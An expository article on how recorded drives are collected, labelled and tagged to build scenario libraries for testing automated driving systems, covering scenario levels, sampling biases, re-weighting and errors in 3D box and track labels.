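# Tagging recorded drives to build scenario libraries for testing automated vehicles

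## Why automated vehicles are tested on scenarios

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, either everywhere or within set conditions. In ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Vocabulary* (2022), the term covers Levels 3 to 5 of the industry's scale of driving automation. At Level 2, a car may steer and brake, but the driver watches the road and remains responsible. From Level 3 upwards, nobody has to watch the road while the system is on, and a Level 4 vehicle may have no driver at all. The developer therefore has to show beforehand that the system can handle the traffic it will meet on its own.

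Carmakers have mostly proved driver assistance systems by driving many test kilometres. This takes too long for an ADS because serious crashes are so rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a test fleet would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. A functional change to the system would mean starting again. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. That is strong evidence, but it comes from a service already open to the public.

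A developer deciding whether to start such a service needs a faster method. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one. Waymo collects conflicts that other road users start, such as a sudden lane change or a car running a red light at speed. It tests each candidate version of its software on them, mostly in simulation, and compares the results with those of a modeled sober driver whose eyes are on the conflict. The evaluation has to fit into several weeks.

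Somebody has to choose the situations an automated vehicle is tested on, and a developer who chooses badly can pass every test and still know little about how the vehicle will perform on the road. Recorded drives partly solve this problem, because the situations come from real traffic and the recordings give some idea of how common each one is.

### One cut-in, described at three levels

Suppose a car fitted with cameras, radar and LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance) is driving along a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a car doing 25 m/s moves into its lane 20 m ahead. The recording car is called the ego vehicle because engineers describe the situation from its viewpoint. When they later rebuild the situation as a test, the vehicle with the automated driving system (ADS) takes the ego role. The log is the time-stamped recording of the sensor data and the vehicle's own motion and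 position during the drive. A log may run for hours, and this cut-in takes up a few seconds of it.

Those few seconds are a scenario, a traffic situation and how it develops over time, as the ego vehicle encounters it. In *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2020) describe a scenario as including the ego vehicle's activities or goals, the fixed surroundings, the other road users and every event relevant to the ego vehicle. A scenario lasts from the first relevant event to the last. Scenarios can overlap, so the cut-in might happen during a longer one, such as a drive through rain towards an exit.

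Engineers describe the same cut-in in three ways, each more specific than the last. The ranges below and the 5 s duration are only illustrations.

| Level | Form | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario category | Words, or tags (attached keywords) | "Cut-in": a car moves from the next lane into the ego vehicle's lane, ahead of it |
| Logical scenario | Named parameters, each with a range or a distribution | Gap 5 to 60 m; ego speed 20 to 36 m/s; other car's speed 15 to 36 m/s; lane change lasting 2 to 8 s |
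| Concrete scenario | One value for every parameter | Gap 20 m; ego speed 30 m/s; other car's speed 25 m/s; lane change lasting 5 s |

Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. In the concrete version, this is 20 m divided by 5 m/s, so the ego vehicle would reach the other car's bumper in 4 s if neither car changed speed.

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer introduced the three levels in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). They examined what each development phase in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, needs from a scenario. These needs conflict, because experts who discuss hazards at the start want natural language, engineers who write technical requirements want ranges of measurable quantities in a formal notation, and tests need exact values that a machine can read and repeat. They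 therefore proposed functional, logical and concrete scenarios, and a way to get from each to the next. Their functional scenario is a description in a fixed vocabulary, very close to what de Gelder and Op den Camp call a scenario category.

Categories can also overlap, so one recorded cut-in may belong to "cut-in", "cut-in by a truck" and "driving in rain". De Gelder and Op den Camp see an advantage in splitting the question of completeness into whether the list of categories is long enough and whether each category includes enough of its possible variations. The second question is harder because it concerns quantities that vary continuously, while the first involves counting separate items.

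A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones. Even a coarse grid of ten values for each of the four cut-in parameters gives 10,000 tests, many of them uninformative. For example, the ranges in the table allow the ego vehicle to drive at 20 m/s and the other car at 36 m/s, so that the other car pulls away. Menzel and colleagues let a logical scenario include conditions that link its parameters, for instance that the overtaking car is the faster one. But Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, found that users had largely ignored this option and that OpenSCENARIO XML, a standard file format for scenarios, had never included it.

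Neurohr and colleagues also found an ambiguity in the concrete level. The 2018 definition leaves open whether a concrete scenario fixes only the starting conditions or the entire course of events. The distinction hardly matters for a log, where everything has already happened, but it matters a great deal in a test. If the driver of the recording car braked when the other car moved over, the ADS must still be free to brake harder, change lane or do nothing. The test can therefore fix how the situation begins and how the other car behaves, but not how the ego vehicle responds. For this reason, they separate concrete scenarios before a run, which need vehicle models to play them out, from those after a run, which are complete histories.

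Some researchers add a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between scenarios described in words and those defined by parameter ranges. An abstract scenario sets out conditions in formal logic, for example that a slower car enters the ego vehicle's lane close ahead, and software then finds sequences of events that satisfy these conditions. OpenSCENARIO DSL, a scenario language standardised in 2022, largely works this way.

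### Scenarios and test cases

People in the field often use "scenario" and "test case" interchangeably, but de Gelder and Op den Camp distinguish them. A scenario describes something that can happen or has happened on the road, while a test case is something a tester runs on a given system. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a test case as a scenario enriched with pass/fail criteria. The cut-in at 20 m is a scenario regardless of who is driving. It becomes a test case when an engineer picks a version of an ADS, a simulator or test track to run it on, and a criterion such as "no contact".

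A third term, "test scenario", adds to the confusion. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2020) treated it as a near-synonym of "test case" and avoided it. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) uses it only for the conditions of a test, excluding the criteria, the measurements and the reference value for what counts as acceptable.

The choice of test cases depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the road, speed, weather, traffic and time-of-day conditions in which a developer designs an ADS to work. De Gelder and Op den Camp draw the known scenarios and the ODD as overlapping areas within the real world, which contains every situation that traffic can produce. Test cases come from the overlap.

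Known scenarios outside the ODD need no test. For example, Waymo's ride-hailing service did not use limited-access highways in 2022, so it did not need to be tested on a cut-in at 30 m/s, although the same cut-in is a basic test for a motorway system. The system may also meet situations inside the ODD that no known scenario covers, and nobody has written tests for these. A motorcycle that squeezes between two lanes and then moves in front of the ego vehicle would be one such situation if nobody had recorded or thought of it. Ideally, the known scenarios would cover the whole ODD.

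A vehicle designed for dry weather can still drive into a cloudburst, but the 2020 diagram treats tests outside the ODD as unnecessary because nobody expects the system to respond there. The 2024 version replaces the ODD with the target operational domain, meaning the conditions the vehicle actually meets. De Gelder and colleagues want developers to reduce the difference between the two domains, because nobody can guarantee safety in conditions that the designers left out. They also broaden "known" to include test scenarios that lie between recorded ones, since testers sample and interpolate. A cut-in at 21 m therefore counts as known even if every recorded gap was 20 m or 22 m.

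### Where the method came from

Researchers were sorting crashes into types before anyone had an automated driving system to test. In 2007 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, published a list of pre-crash scenarios built from 2004 crash records, each describing how the vehicles were moving and what went wrong just before the impact. Its 2019 successor lists 36 types, based on crashes from 2011 to 2015. According to Rao, Deosthale and colleagues in *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements* (2021), nine groups of these types account for 94% of the fatal crashes and 89% of the police-reported crashes in which a light vehicle made the critical move. One type is a lane change between vehicles travelling in the same direction, which would often include crashes that follow a cut-in.

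A crash list shows which situations hurt people. It leaves out the far more numerous cut-ins that end without a crash, so testers cannot use it alone to calculate the share of cut-ins that end in one. The crashes also involved human drivers, and Rao and colleagues caution that an automated driving system (ADS) may have a different pattern of crashes.

The German project PEGASUS combined crash data with data from ordinary driving. It ran from January 2016 to June 2019 with funding from the federal economics ministry. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) coordinated the work, and its *PEGASUS* page lists 17 partners, including Audi, BMW, Bosch, Daimler and Volkswagen. According to the Federal Highway Research Institute, the project's test example was a Level 3 "motorway chauffeur", which lets drivers do other things until it prompts them to take over.

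*Database Approach for the Sign-Off Process of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues, 2017) describes the project's central database. The partners filled it with crash records, field trials, recordings of everyday driving, simulator runs and expert knowledge, all converted to one format. Software then calculated the probability that a given scenario was under way at each moment of a recording, cut out the matching snippets and grouped them into logical scenarios. Each snippet added a data point to the distributions of that scenario's parameters, so a recorded cut-in was useful even when nothing dangerous happened.

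TNO, a Dutch research organisation, was developing a similar method called StreetWise. Elrofai, Paardekooper and colleagues published the first report on it, *StreetWise*, in July 2018. The method also mines scenarios from real driving, with a particular focus on exposure, or how often each kind of scenario occurs per kilometre or hour. *Common Methodology for Data-Driven Scenario-Based Safety Assurance in the HEADSTART Project* (2020) describes how the European project HEADSTART later drew on both methods, and on the French project MOOVE, to develop a common one.

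The safety standard ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a camera with no fault can still fail to detect a car against low sun. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards like this, which come from the limits of a system that works as built. A preliminary version appeared in 2019, and the 2022 edition extended the scope to all levels of automation. It has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. Recorded drives help with both, because they supply known scenarios to test and reveal ones that nobody had listed. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025.

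### From drive to test set

Pütz and colleagues divide the work into seven steps. De Gelder and colleagues have nine, because they go on to running the tests and monitoring the vehicles in service. The stretch from the drive to the test set, the concrete scenarios chosen to judge one version of an ADS, runs roughly as follows:

1. Record drives and store them as logs.
2. Label the road users and the road in the sensor data, for instance with a 3D box that follows the car as it cuts in.
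3. Attach tags to road users, places and stretches of time, such as "changing lane left" or "rain".
4. Find the stretches that match a scenario category and cut them out.
5. Measure the parameters of each one, and turn the results into logical and concrete scenarios.
6. Derive from them what the ADS must be able to do.
7. Choose the test set from the resulting scenario library, a searchable store of tagged scenarios.
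8. Check how much of the ODD the test set covers, and estimate what the drives have not shown.

Real projects don't always follow this order. A developer who finds a gap at step 8 goes back to step 1 with a list of roads or weather to look for. A mistake at one step also affects later ones. If the labels miss the car that cut in, no search will find the cut-in, and the count of cut-ins per kilometre will be too low. De Gelder and colleagues also send data back to the start once an ADS is in service, because the first round will have missed some scenarios and traffic changes.

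## Collecting the drives

A collection vehicle is usually an ordinary car or truck with extra sensors on its roof and around its body. The number of sensors varies widely. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, count six cameras, one LiDAR and five radars on the car that recorded nuScenes, a widely used public dataset from Boston and Singapore. The truck that recorded TruckDrive, a dataset of American motorway driving, had eleven cameras, ten LiDARs and ten radars.

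### What the vehicle records

Each kind of sensor records different information about the cut-in. Cameras capture the lane markings and the other car's indicator, but software has to infer distance from the images. LiDAR measures the 20 m gap directly by timing laser light. Radar also measures distance, and the change in frequency of the reflected wave gives the closing speed of 5 m/s. Some LiDARs measure speed in a similar way, including the long-range one in *TruckDrive* (2026). Radar works better than cameras or LiDAR in rain and fog. A satellite receiver and inertial sensors track the ego vehicle's motion, and its internal data network adds details such as speed and braking.

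These readings need a common clock. Suppose the LiDAR timestamps lag the camera's by 50 ms. The two cars are travelling the same way, so the gap between them changes by only 25 cm. But the ego vehicle covers 1.5 m, so a broken-down car on the hard shoulder would appear 1.5 m away from its position in the camera image. *A Multi-Vehicle Dataset with Camera, LiDAR, and Radar Sensors* (2026) describes preventing this error by triggering sensors and timestamping readings in hardware, then correcting for delays on the data connection. In *UrbanV2X*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aligned a vehicle's sensors with others at the roadside using the Precision Time Protocol, which synchronises the clocks of networked devices.

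An ordinary satellite fix can be several metres off, enough to put a car in the wrong lane. The vehicle in the multi-vehicle dataset corrects its fix with data from a reference station less than 1 km away, which gives its position to about 1 cm, 100 times a second. A car travelling at 30 m/s moves 30 cm between readings, so the researchers interpolate. They also put similar equipment on the other vehicles to record their true positions. This isn't possible on a public motorway, where the other cars belong to strangers.

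Developers can look up the vehicle's position on a map to find details such as the number of lanes, the speed limit or the distance to the next exit. Some make their own detailed maps. Others use OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit. Kroth and colleagues warn that its entries may be inconsistent or out of date.

Six 8-megapixel cameras storing ten frames a second at one byte per pixel would produce about 1.7 TB an hour before compression. To save space, a developer can keep only the objects that the car's software detected, with their positions and speeds. Reichenbächer, Rasch and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Scenarios in Field Data to Enable Validation of Highly Automated Driving*, searched data of this kind from Mercedes-Benz vehicles for cut-ins. But if the software missed a car during the drive, there are no images to check later. The German research centre FZI saved space by selectively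 recording relevant traffic situations for its FZI-AURA dataset, according to idw's *Einfach bessere Daten* (2026). Selective recording makes it harder to work out how often a situation occurs, because that calculation must include the uneventful kilometres.

Privacy law limits what developers can do with the footage. Uber, which collects road recordings for companies that develop automated vehicles, leaves faces unblurred. Its *Responsibly collecting roadway data* explains that perception software has to recognise real faces, and that eye contact or a turn of the head can show that a pedestrian is about to cross. In Europe, Uber's legal basis is "legitimate interest". It stores European recordings on servers in the region, though it may let people in other countries access them, and anyone who thinks a car filmed them can ask for access or deletion. Waymo has a portal for similar requests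 from German residents and uses no facial recognition. FZI anonymised the sensitive parts of its images before publishing its dataset for anyone to download.

### Choosing routes, hours and weather

Kroth and colleagues propose a way to plan recordings. They list the scenarios they want, break each one down into elements such as road layout, road users and weather, and check which elements existing datasets lack. Then they look for places to record the missing ones. OpenStreetMap helps them find cobbled streets, low bridges or tram crossings, and the weather service Open-Meteo gives a rough idea of conditions. No comparable database exists for roadworks or for what other road users will do, so the crew can only record these by chance. After each round of recording, the planners check what is still missing and send the vehicle out again.

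To record cut-ins, planners can choose busy motorway junctions at rush hour, where drivers change lanes often, but they cannot arrange for another driver to pull in 20 m ahead.

Planners also have to decide whether to visit many places or return to the same ones. For *Boreas Road Trip*, Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) drove nine routes repeatedly, collecting 60 sequences over 643 km, so that the same road appears in different traffic and sometimes in different weather. Repeating routes makes it easier to see the effect of a change in conditions, but covers fewer kinds of road. TruckDrive's 3,828 sequences were recorded over two years, yet 48% of the data come from autumn and only 5% from summer. Developers sometimes travel to get the weather they need. Waymo did winter training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York regions to prepare for snow (Quartz, 2026).

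When Waymo enters a new city, people drive its cars first. Waymo (2026) announced in February that a fleet of Jaguar I-PACEs would begin manual driving in Sacramento. In Munich, Waymo plans to start with manual driving and mapping, then let the ADS drive with a trained specialist behind the wheel, and then remove the specialist. The plan lists 17 districts, and testing typically runs around the clock. Waymo doesn't give the distance or hours of manual driving in either announcement.

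Uber is collecting data on a larger scale and plans to deploy 500 sensor-equipped Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars in 2026 for partners including Avride, Waymo and WeRide, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors*. *Uber’s Fleet Of 500 Data-Collection Vehicles To Hit the Road This Year* (Da Costa) puts the fleet's output at 2 million miles a month, or roughly 215 km per car per day. Uber also works with outside fleet owners who put sensors on ordinary vehicles. Guo (2026) argues on Uber's behalf in *Accelerating the world’s autonomous future* that rare situations only turn up over a large amount of driving, and that the company's trips already span cities, suburbs and airports at all hours.

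### Manual drives and the alternatives

A manual drive is one in which a person, not the ADS, drives the recording vehicle. Developers can also draw on several other sources:

| Source | What it captures | What it misses | What determines the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual drives | Traffic all around the vehicle, and a person's response to it | How others respond to an ADS | The planned routes and hours, and the driver's style |
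| ADS drives with a safety driver | The same surroundings, the ADS's decisions and how others respond to them | How a situation would have ended if the safety driver had not taken over | Roads on which the developer already trusts the ADS enough to test it |
| Driverless fleets | The same, with nobody at the wheel to take over | Roads and weather outside the service | Where and when passengers travel |
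| Customer cars with upload triggers | Unusual events from many drivers and places | Anything that does not set off the trigger | The trigger, and who buys the car |
| Drones and roadside cameras | All the traffic on one stretch of road | Events before and after that stretch | The site and, for drones, daylight and calm weather |

*The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) compared several of these methods and rated drones best for capturing natural behaviour, because drivers hardly notice a drone 100 m or more up. From above, no vehicle hides another, and nobody can recognise a driver. But the drone covered only about 420 m of motorway and flew only in daytime, in sunny and windless weather. A car doing 30 m/s crosses that stretch in 14 s, so the video might show a whole cut-in but not what the drivers were doing a minute earlier. Roadside cameras work in most weather but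 stay in one place, and drivers who mistake them for speed cameras may change their behaviour.

Researchers differ on the cost and effort of each method. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates roadside sensors and drones as much cheaper than recording from vehicles. Krajewski and colleagues think ordinary cars with factory-fitted sensors take less effort than drones, since their owners would be driving anyway, while a drone needs a pilot on site and permission to fly. The comparison depends largely on the vehicle, because a test car with a full set of sensors is expensive to build and maintain. The Krajewski team's drone also captured 45,000 km of traffic in 16.5 hours, more than any single car could record in that time.

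Customer cars provide far more kilometres, but uploading all their recordings would be impractical. Engineers therefore set a trigger, such as hard braking, and the car sends only the seconds around it. In the cut-in, a driver who eases off at once needs to decelerate at only about 0.6 m/s² to match the other car's speed before the gap closes. A trigger set at 3 m/s² would miss this event but catch the same manoeuvre when the driver reacted late, so the collection would make cut-ins look more dangerous than they are. The developer also needs to log how far all the cars drove to calculate the rate of recorded events per kilometre.

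Some collection cars run an ADS in the background without letting it control the vehicle, which engineers call shadow mode. *Uber launches an 'AV Labs' division to gather driving data* describes Uber's plan to alert a partner company whenever the driver acts differently from the partner's software. Tesla has used a similar approach for a decade, with millions of customer cars. A disagreement gives engineers a reason to look at that part of the log, though the driver may have made the poorer choice.

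Manual drives remain useful because a developer can start them before it has a working ADS or permission to use one in a new city. They also record how people drive and how others respond, which later helps engineers decide what the ADS should do. Reichenbächer and colleagues add that even simulating every possible variant of a scenario would take too many resources, so they want to concentrate on variants that are reasonably likely in real traffic. This requires data on how scenarios occur there.

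### Biases in the recordings

Professional drivers on a collection campaign are probably more careful than average. They may make room for a car drifting towards their lane before a conflict develops, so the log contains a milder event than another driver would have had. Krajewski and colleagues note that drivers who know they are being recorded may behave differently, and that volunteers may not represent drivers in general. Other road users may also react to conspicuous sensors on the car's roof.

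The ego vehicle's behaviour affects which events occur. If the recording driver stays 60 m behind the next vehicle, a car 5 m long can move in 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle and still have 35 m in front of it. If the driver follows at 30 m, the same lane change leaves only 5 m, and hardly anyone would attempt it. A cautious driver may therefore record more cut-ins than an impatient one, and probably gentler ones. Because the recorded rate depends partly on the driver, an ADS that keeps a different distance will have a different rate. Drives with the ADS in control and a safety driver on board can reveal some of the difference, which is a good reason to keep collecting once the ADS can drive.

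Routes and hours are easier to correct for if the developer knows how many kilometres it recorded on each kind of road. Suppose a developer records 10,000 km, mostly on motorways because the cars cover distance quickly there, but the planned service will do 70% of its driving on city streets. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Motorway | City streets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
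| Distance recorded | 8,000 km | 2,000 km | 10,000 km |
| Cut-ins recorded | 800 | 80 | 880 |
| Cut-ins per km | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.088 |
| Share of the service's kilometres | 30% | 70% | 100% |

Dividing the total number of cut-ins by the total kilometres gives 0.088 cut-ins per km. The developer re-weights this rate by multiplying the rate on each road type by that road type's share of the service's driving and adding the results: 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.058 per km. The uncorrected rate was about 50% too high.

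Re-weighting removes the distortion but does not make up for a small sample. The city rate is based on only 80 events but applies to most of the service's driving. If cut-ins occur independently, recording 3,000 km on motorways and 7,000 km in the city would have reduced the statistical error in the final rate by about a quarter.

A developer who used a fleet's logs to estimate what an average commuter encounters would have to correct for time of day as well as road type. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) compares crash records with traffic volumes in US cities. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human drivers crash at 2 to 6 times the average rate, depending on the day. Those hours account for only 1.5% of human mileage but four times that share of Waymo's, because people want rides home at night.

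Each factor added to the weighting splits the data further. Two road types, four times of day and three kinds of weather already make 24 combinations, and a campaign may have recorded no kilometres in some of them. Re-weighting cannot correct for these gaps. Re-weighting by road and hour also does not remove the effect of the driver's style, which is present in every kilometre.

A shortage of severe events is harder to fix, because even a long campaign records few or no serious crashes. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) describes naturalistic data as a mix of typical driving and lower-severity incidents, and recommends combining several sources. The developer must then make sure they all cover the same ODD. For example, crash records from icy country roads would not help much with a service that runs only in dry cities.

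In 2022, Waymo described how it adds police crash data, dashcam videos of crashes and expert knowledge to its own driving data. Its recordings in San Francisco and Phoenix included new kinds of encounters with pedestrians. Using these recordings and public records of severe collisions, its engineers wrote tests in which someone breaks away from a crowd and steps into the vehicle's path.

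## Labelling road users and roads in camera and LiDAR data

A log contains images, laser points and a record of the ego vehicle's motion, but it doesn't identify a car that cuts in. People or software have to label the data before engineers can find or count cut-ins, because most later steps use only the labels.

### From raw frames to tracks

Labelling starts with combining the camera and LiDAR data. Engineers know where each sensor sits on the vehicle and which way it faces, so software can calculate where each laser point falls in the camera image. The software then labels the points that land on a car in the image as "car" and uses them to measure the car's distance.

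Distant objects return few points, so software also merges successive scans after subtracting the ego vehicle's movement. Other vehicles also move between scans, which smears their points and limits how much merging helps. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes an automatic labelling system at Waymo that gained little from merging more than five scans.

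An annotator or a detection model then fits a box around each road user. Seven numbers define the box: three for the position of its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading. The box should enclose the whole vehicle, including the sides that no sensor recorded.

A tracker links the boxes over time into a track. It uses a car's recent positions to predict where the car will be in the next scan, and gives the best-matching box the same identity number. A car doesn't change length, so its size for the whole track can come from the frames with the best view. Its speed is the distance between successive boxes divided by the time between them. For the cut-in, the finished track has a class ("car"), a fixed size and, for every tenth of a second, a position, a heading and a speed close to 25 m/s. Labellers can store the track in OpenLABEL, a common format from the standards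 body ASAM.

### Lanes, signals and crossings

The box gives the other car's position relative to the ego vehicle. Adding the ego vehicle's position and heading puts the other car on a map, which shows the lane it is in. In *Real-world Test Drive Vehicle Data Management System*, Klitzke, Koch and colleagues do this matching after the drive because it has to wait for an accurate position. It is one of several processing steps, another of which adds weather data. New steps can also run on old recordings, so engineers who later need the road type don't have to repeat the drive.

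*Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) describes how a team mapped the roads for the KITScenes dataset. Software proposed labels for traffic signs and people verified them. People drew the lanes by hand and recorded which signs and signals apply to each lane, because reliable automatic map labelling is still an open problem. Linking signals to lanes matters at a junction where the left-turn light is red and the one beside it is green. The map also needs outlines of pedestrian crossings so that software can tell a person on the crossing from one standing next to it.

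Software can draw some lane lines from video. *SparseLaneSTP* (2026) keeps only the markings close to the car, where detection is most reliable, and joins them along the car's path. Labels that rely on LiDAR to locate the lines get noisy further ahead, where few laser points hit the road.

### People, models, or both

Annotators work in a viewer that shows the point cloud and the camera images together. Labelling every frame by hand takes a long time, so they may label only some frames and let software fill in the boxes for the frames in between. *Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?* (2026) mentions a dataset in which people labelled every twentieth LiDAR frame, and warns that filling in the rest may introduce errors when a vehicle's motion isn't linear, as in a lane change.

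People also disagree about where a box belongs. The usual measure is overlap, the volume two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. Qi and colleagues had experienced labellers redo five 20-second recordings from the public Waymo Open Dataset. The new boxes overlapped the published ones by 81% on average, with 86% within 30 m and 73% beyond 50 m. Ignoring height, the average was 88%, about what a shift of 0.3 m lengthwise or 0.1 m sideways would produce for a car 4.8 m long and 1.8 m wide. In *LATTE* (2019), which tested a labelling tool, pairs of volunteers who labelled the same objects reached 84.5% overlap.

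Auto-labelling replaces the annotator with a model that runs after the drive. The model can therefore take longer to process each frame and use frames recorded later. Once the car in the cut-in is directly ahead, the LiDAR reaches only its rear, but a few seconds earlier the laser also hit its side, so the model can measure the car's length from those frames. Waymo's system detects objects, tracks them and then refines each box using the whole track. For parked vehicles, 57% of the refined boxes had at least 80% overlap, compared with 50% when using a single frame. *DetZero* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) improved the tracking by running it forwards and backwards through the recording and merging the results.

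Both groups compared their systems with human labellers on the same five recordings. They used average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more of the real vehicles and reports fewer false ones. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the published box enough.

| Who labelled the vehicles | Average precision at 70% overlap | At 80% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced people | 86.5 | 60.5 |
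| Waymo's system (Qi and colleagues) | 85.4 | 56.9 |
| DetZero (Ma and colleagues) | 90.2 | 67.6 |

The five recordings total less than two minutes of driving, and the published labels depended partly on human judgement. A model trained on the same dataset may also score well because it has learned that dataset's peculiarities.

Models do worse on data unlike their training data. In *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer*, Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026) used detectors trained on car data to label recordings made from a bicycle in Munich. Compared with boxes that a person had checked, the labels scored 79.6 for vehicles, 60.2 for cyclists and 51.7 for pedestrians. The test was lenient, accepting a box if its centre was within a set distance of the checked box's centre, with thresholds from 0.5 to 4 m. A developer who fits a new sensor or moves to a new country should therefore check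 the accuracy of auto-labels on its own data.

Even so, detectors that the Munich team trained on these labels were more accurate than the labels. Training evens out many individual mistakes, which helps explain why developers use auto-labels in bulk. *STELLAR* (2026) has more than 50 million ten-second examples, some labelled by hand and the rest by an auto-labeller trained on the hand-labelled part. *4DLidarOpen* (2026) offers 225 human-labelled sequences and up to 2,000 auto-labelled ones, and uses human labels for validation. Mistakes don't even out this way in a scenario library, because a wrong box in a recorded cut-in remains in that scenario.

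In many projects, a model proposes boxes and people correct them. In *An Efficient Semi-Automated Scheme for Infrastructure LiDAR Annotation* (2023), four annotators worked nearly four times as fast with proposals from a tracker. The proposals also helped an untrained annotator label pedestrians waiting to cross the street. The annotator had missed them without the proposals, because people tend to spot objects in a point cloud by their motion.

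In *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information*, Chen, Khaitan and Djuric (2026) tested models at the automated-truck company Aurora that help with labelling by identifying each vehicle's make, model and generation from images and supplying its factory dimensions. The best model named all three correctly for 98% of vehicles, with an average length error of 0.26 m. It also exposed mistakes in the human labels. Two partly hidden cars had boxes 0.35 m and 0.62 m too short because the annotators had ended the boxes where the laser points stopped.

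### Checking the labels

Checking every label would cost too much. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a development centre that bought labels from outside firms and had its own experts audit them. The worst errors were unlabelled vehicles, including a truck within 25 m of the recording car in a public dataset. An auditor can estimate roughly how many labels are wrong from a random sample, but can't locate the remaining errors that way. Kang and colleagues therefore built software that ranks suspicious labels so that auditors can check the most likely mistakes first.

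One program for finding labelling errors learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are plausible, so it can flag a car labelled as moving at 300 mph. It also checks consistency over time. If a detector finds a truck in the same place frame after frame but the labels have no box there, the annotators probably missed it. In tests, the program found up to 75% of the errors.

Asking several people helps where a single annotator might be guessing. To decide whether a box contains a pedestrian, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, asked two simpler questions, whether it shows a real human and what the person is doing. Eleven people answered each question, and another eleven joined in when they disagreed. The label includes the share of yes answers, so doubtful cases stay visible. The most thorough version took about two minutes of working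 time per box, compared with 44 seconds to draw one.

Annotators can also be too quick to accept a suggested class. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) found that people tend to confirm the suggestion when they are unsure. The effect was clear for kitchen objects in everyday photos and weak or absent in KITTI, a dataset of German street scenes. The finding is still a reason to let some annotators work without seeing the model's suggestion.

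Checking that a labelled vehicle's motion is physically plausible catches a mistake that is hard to see in a single frame. A spinning LiDAR takes about 100 ms to complete a scan, during which the car in the cut-in travels 2.5 m. If an annotator fits the box to points recorded 30 ms after the frame's official time, the box ends up 0.75 m too far forward. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports boxes up to 2.5 m out of place for this reason, with larger errors at higher speeds. Its method moves each laser point to where it would have been at the official time, then looks for a path that fits the moved points and that a real vehicle could drive. Across ten sequences from each of three datasets, the corrected boxes contained 18% to 30% more of the moved points than the original boxes did.

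Penquitt and colleagues (2025) found that existing automatic checks missed up to 66% of the errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels. The KITScenes team had better results with software that looks for defects in finished maps, which is a narrower task.

### Errors that matter later

Missed road users are the most common error in the image datasets that Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated in 2026. By their count, KITTI's original labels left out 41.5% of visible objects, although this includes areas that the first annotators had deliberately skipped. Most of the missing objects were small or partly hidden. When they counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed, the missing ones came to 2.4% of the original label count. But in KITTI's images a car 1.5 m tall drops below 40 pixels at about 27 m, a short distance on a motorway. Auto-labels also miss such objects.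 *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) reports small and partly hidden objects without labels in heavy traffic, and Ma and colleagues found fewer distant pedestrians in their auto-labels than in the human ones. In *Drones as Annotators* (2026), Zhu, Wang and Feng use a drone's overhead view to add hidden vehicles to the LiDAR labels.

The opposite error also occurs. *AutoExpert* (2025) re-annotated a public dataset after finding many boxes with no matching object in the camera images.

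A high score for individual boxes doesn't guarantee usable tracks. If a truck briefly hides a car that is about to cut in, the tracker may end the car's track and start a new one when it reappears. The labels then show one car vanishing from the next lane and another appearing ahead of the ego vehicle, so a search for lane changes would miss the cut-in. If the tracker swaps the identities of two neighbouring cars, the labels show two lane changes that never happened. Ma and colleagues counted a vehicle as fully tracked if a single track matched at least 80% of its boxes. A standard tracker fully tracked 24% of vehicles, and their complete system 58%. This test was harder than the comparison with people because it included vehicles with very few laser points.

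Small labelling errors that vary from frame to frame make speed and heading jitter. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) calculates that a position error of 0.5 m between labels 0.5 s apart can produce a speed error of 1 m/s. In the cut-in, the closing speed is only 5 m/s, so this error could put the time to collision anywhere from 3.3 s to 5 s instead of 4 s. Heading is even more sensitive to labelling errors. If the car moves 3.5 m sideways over the 5 s lane change, it points only about 1.6° away from the lane on average, and a jitter of 2° would hide that angle.

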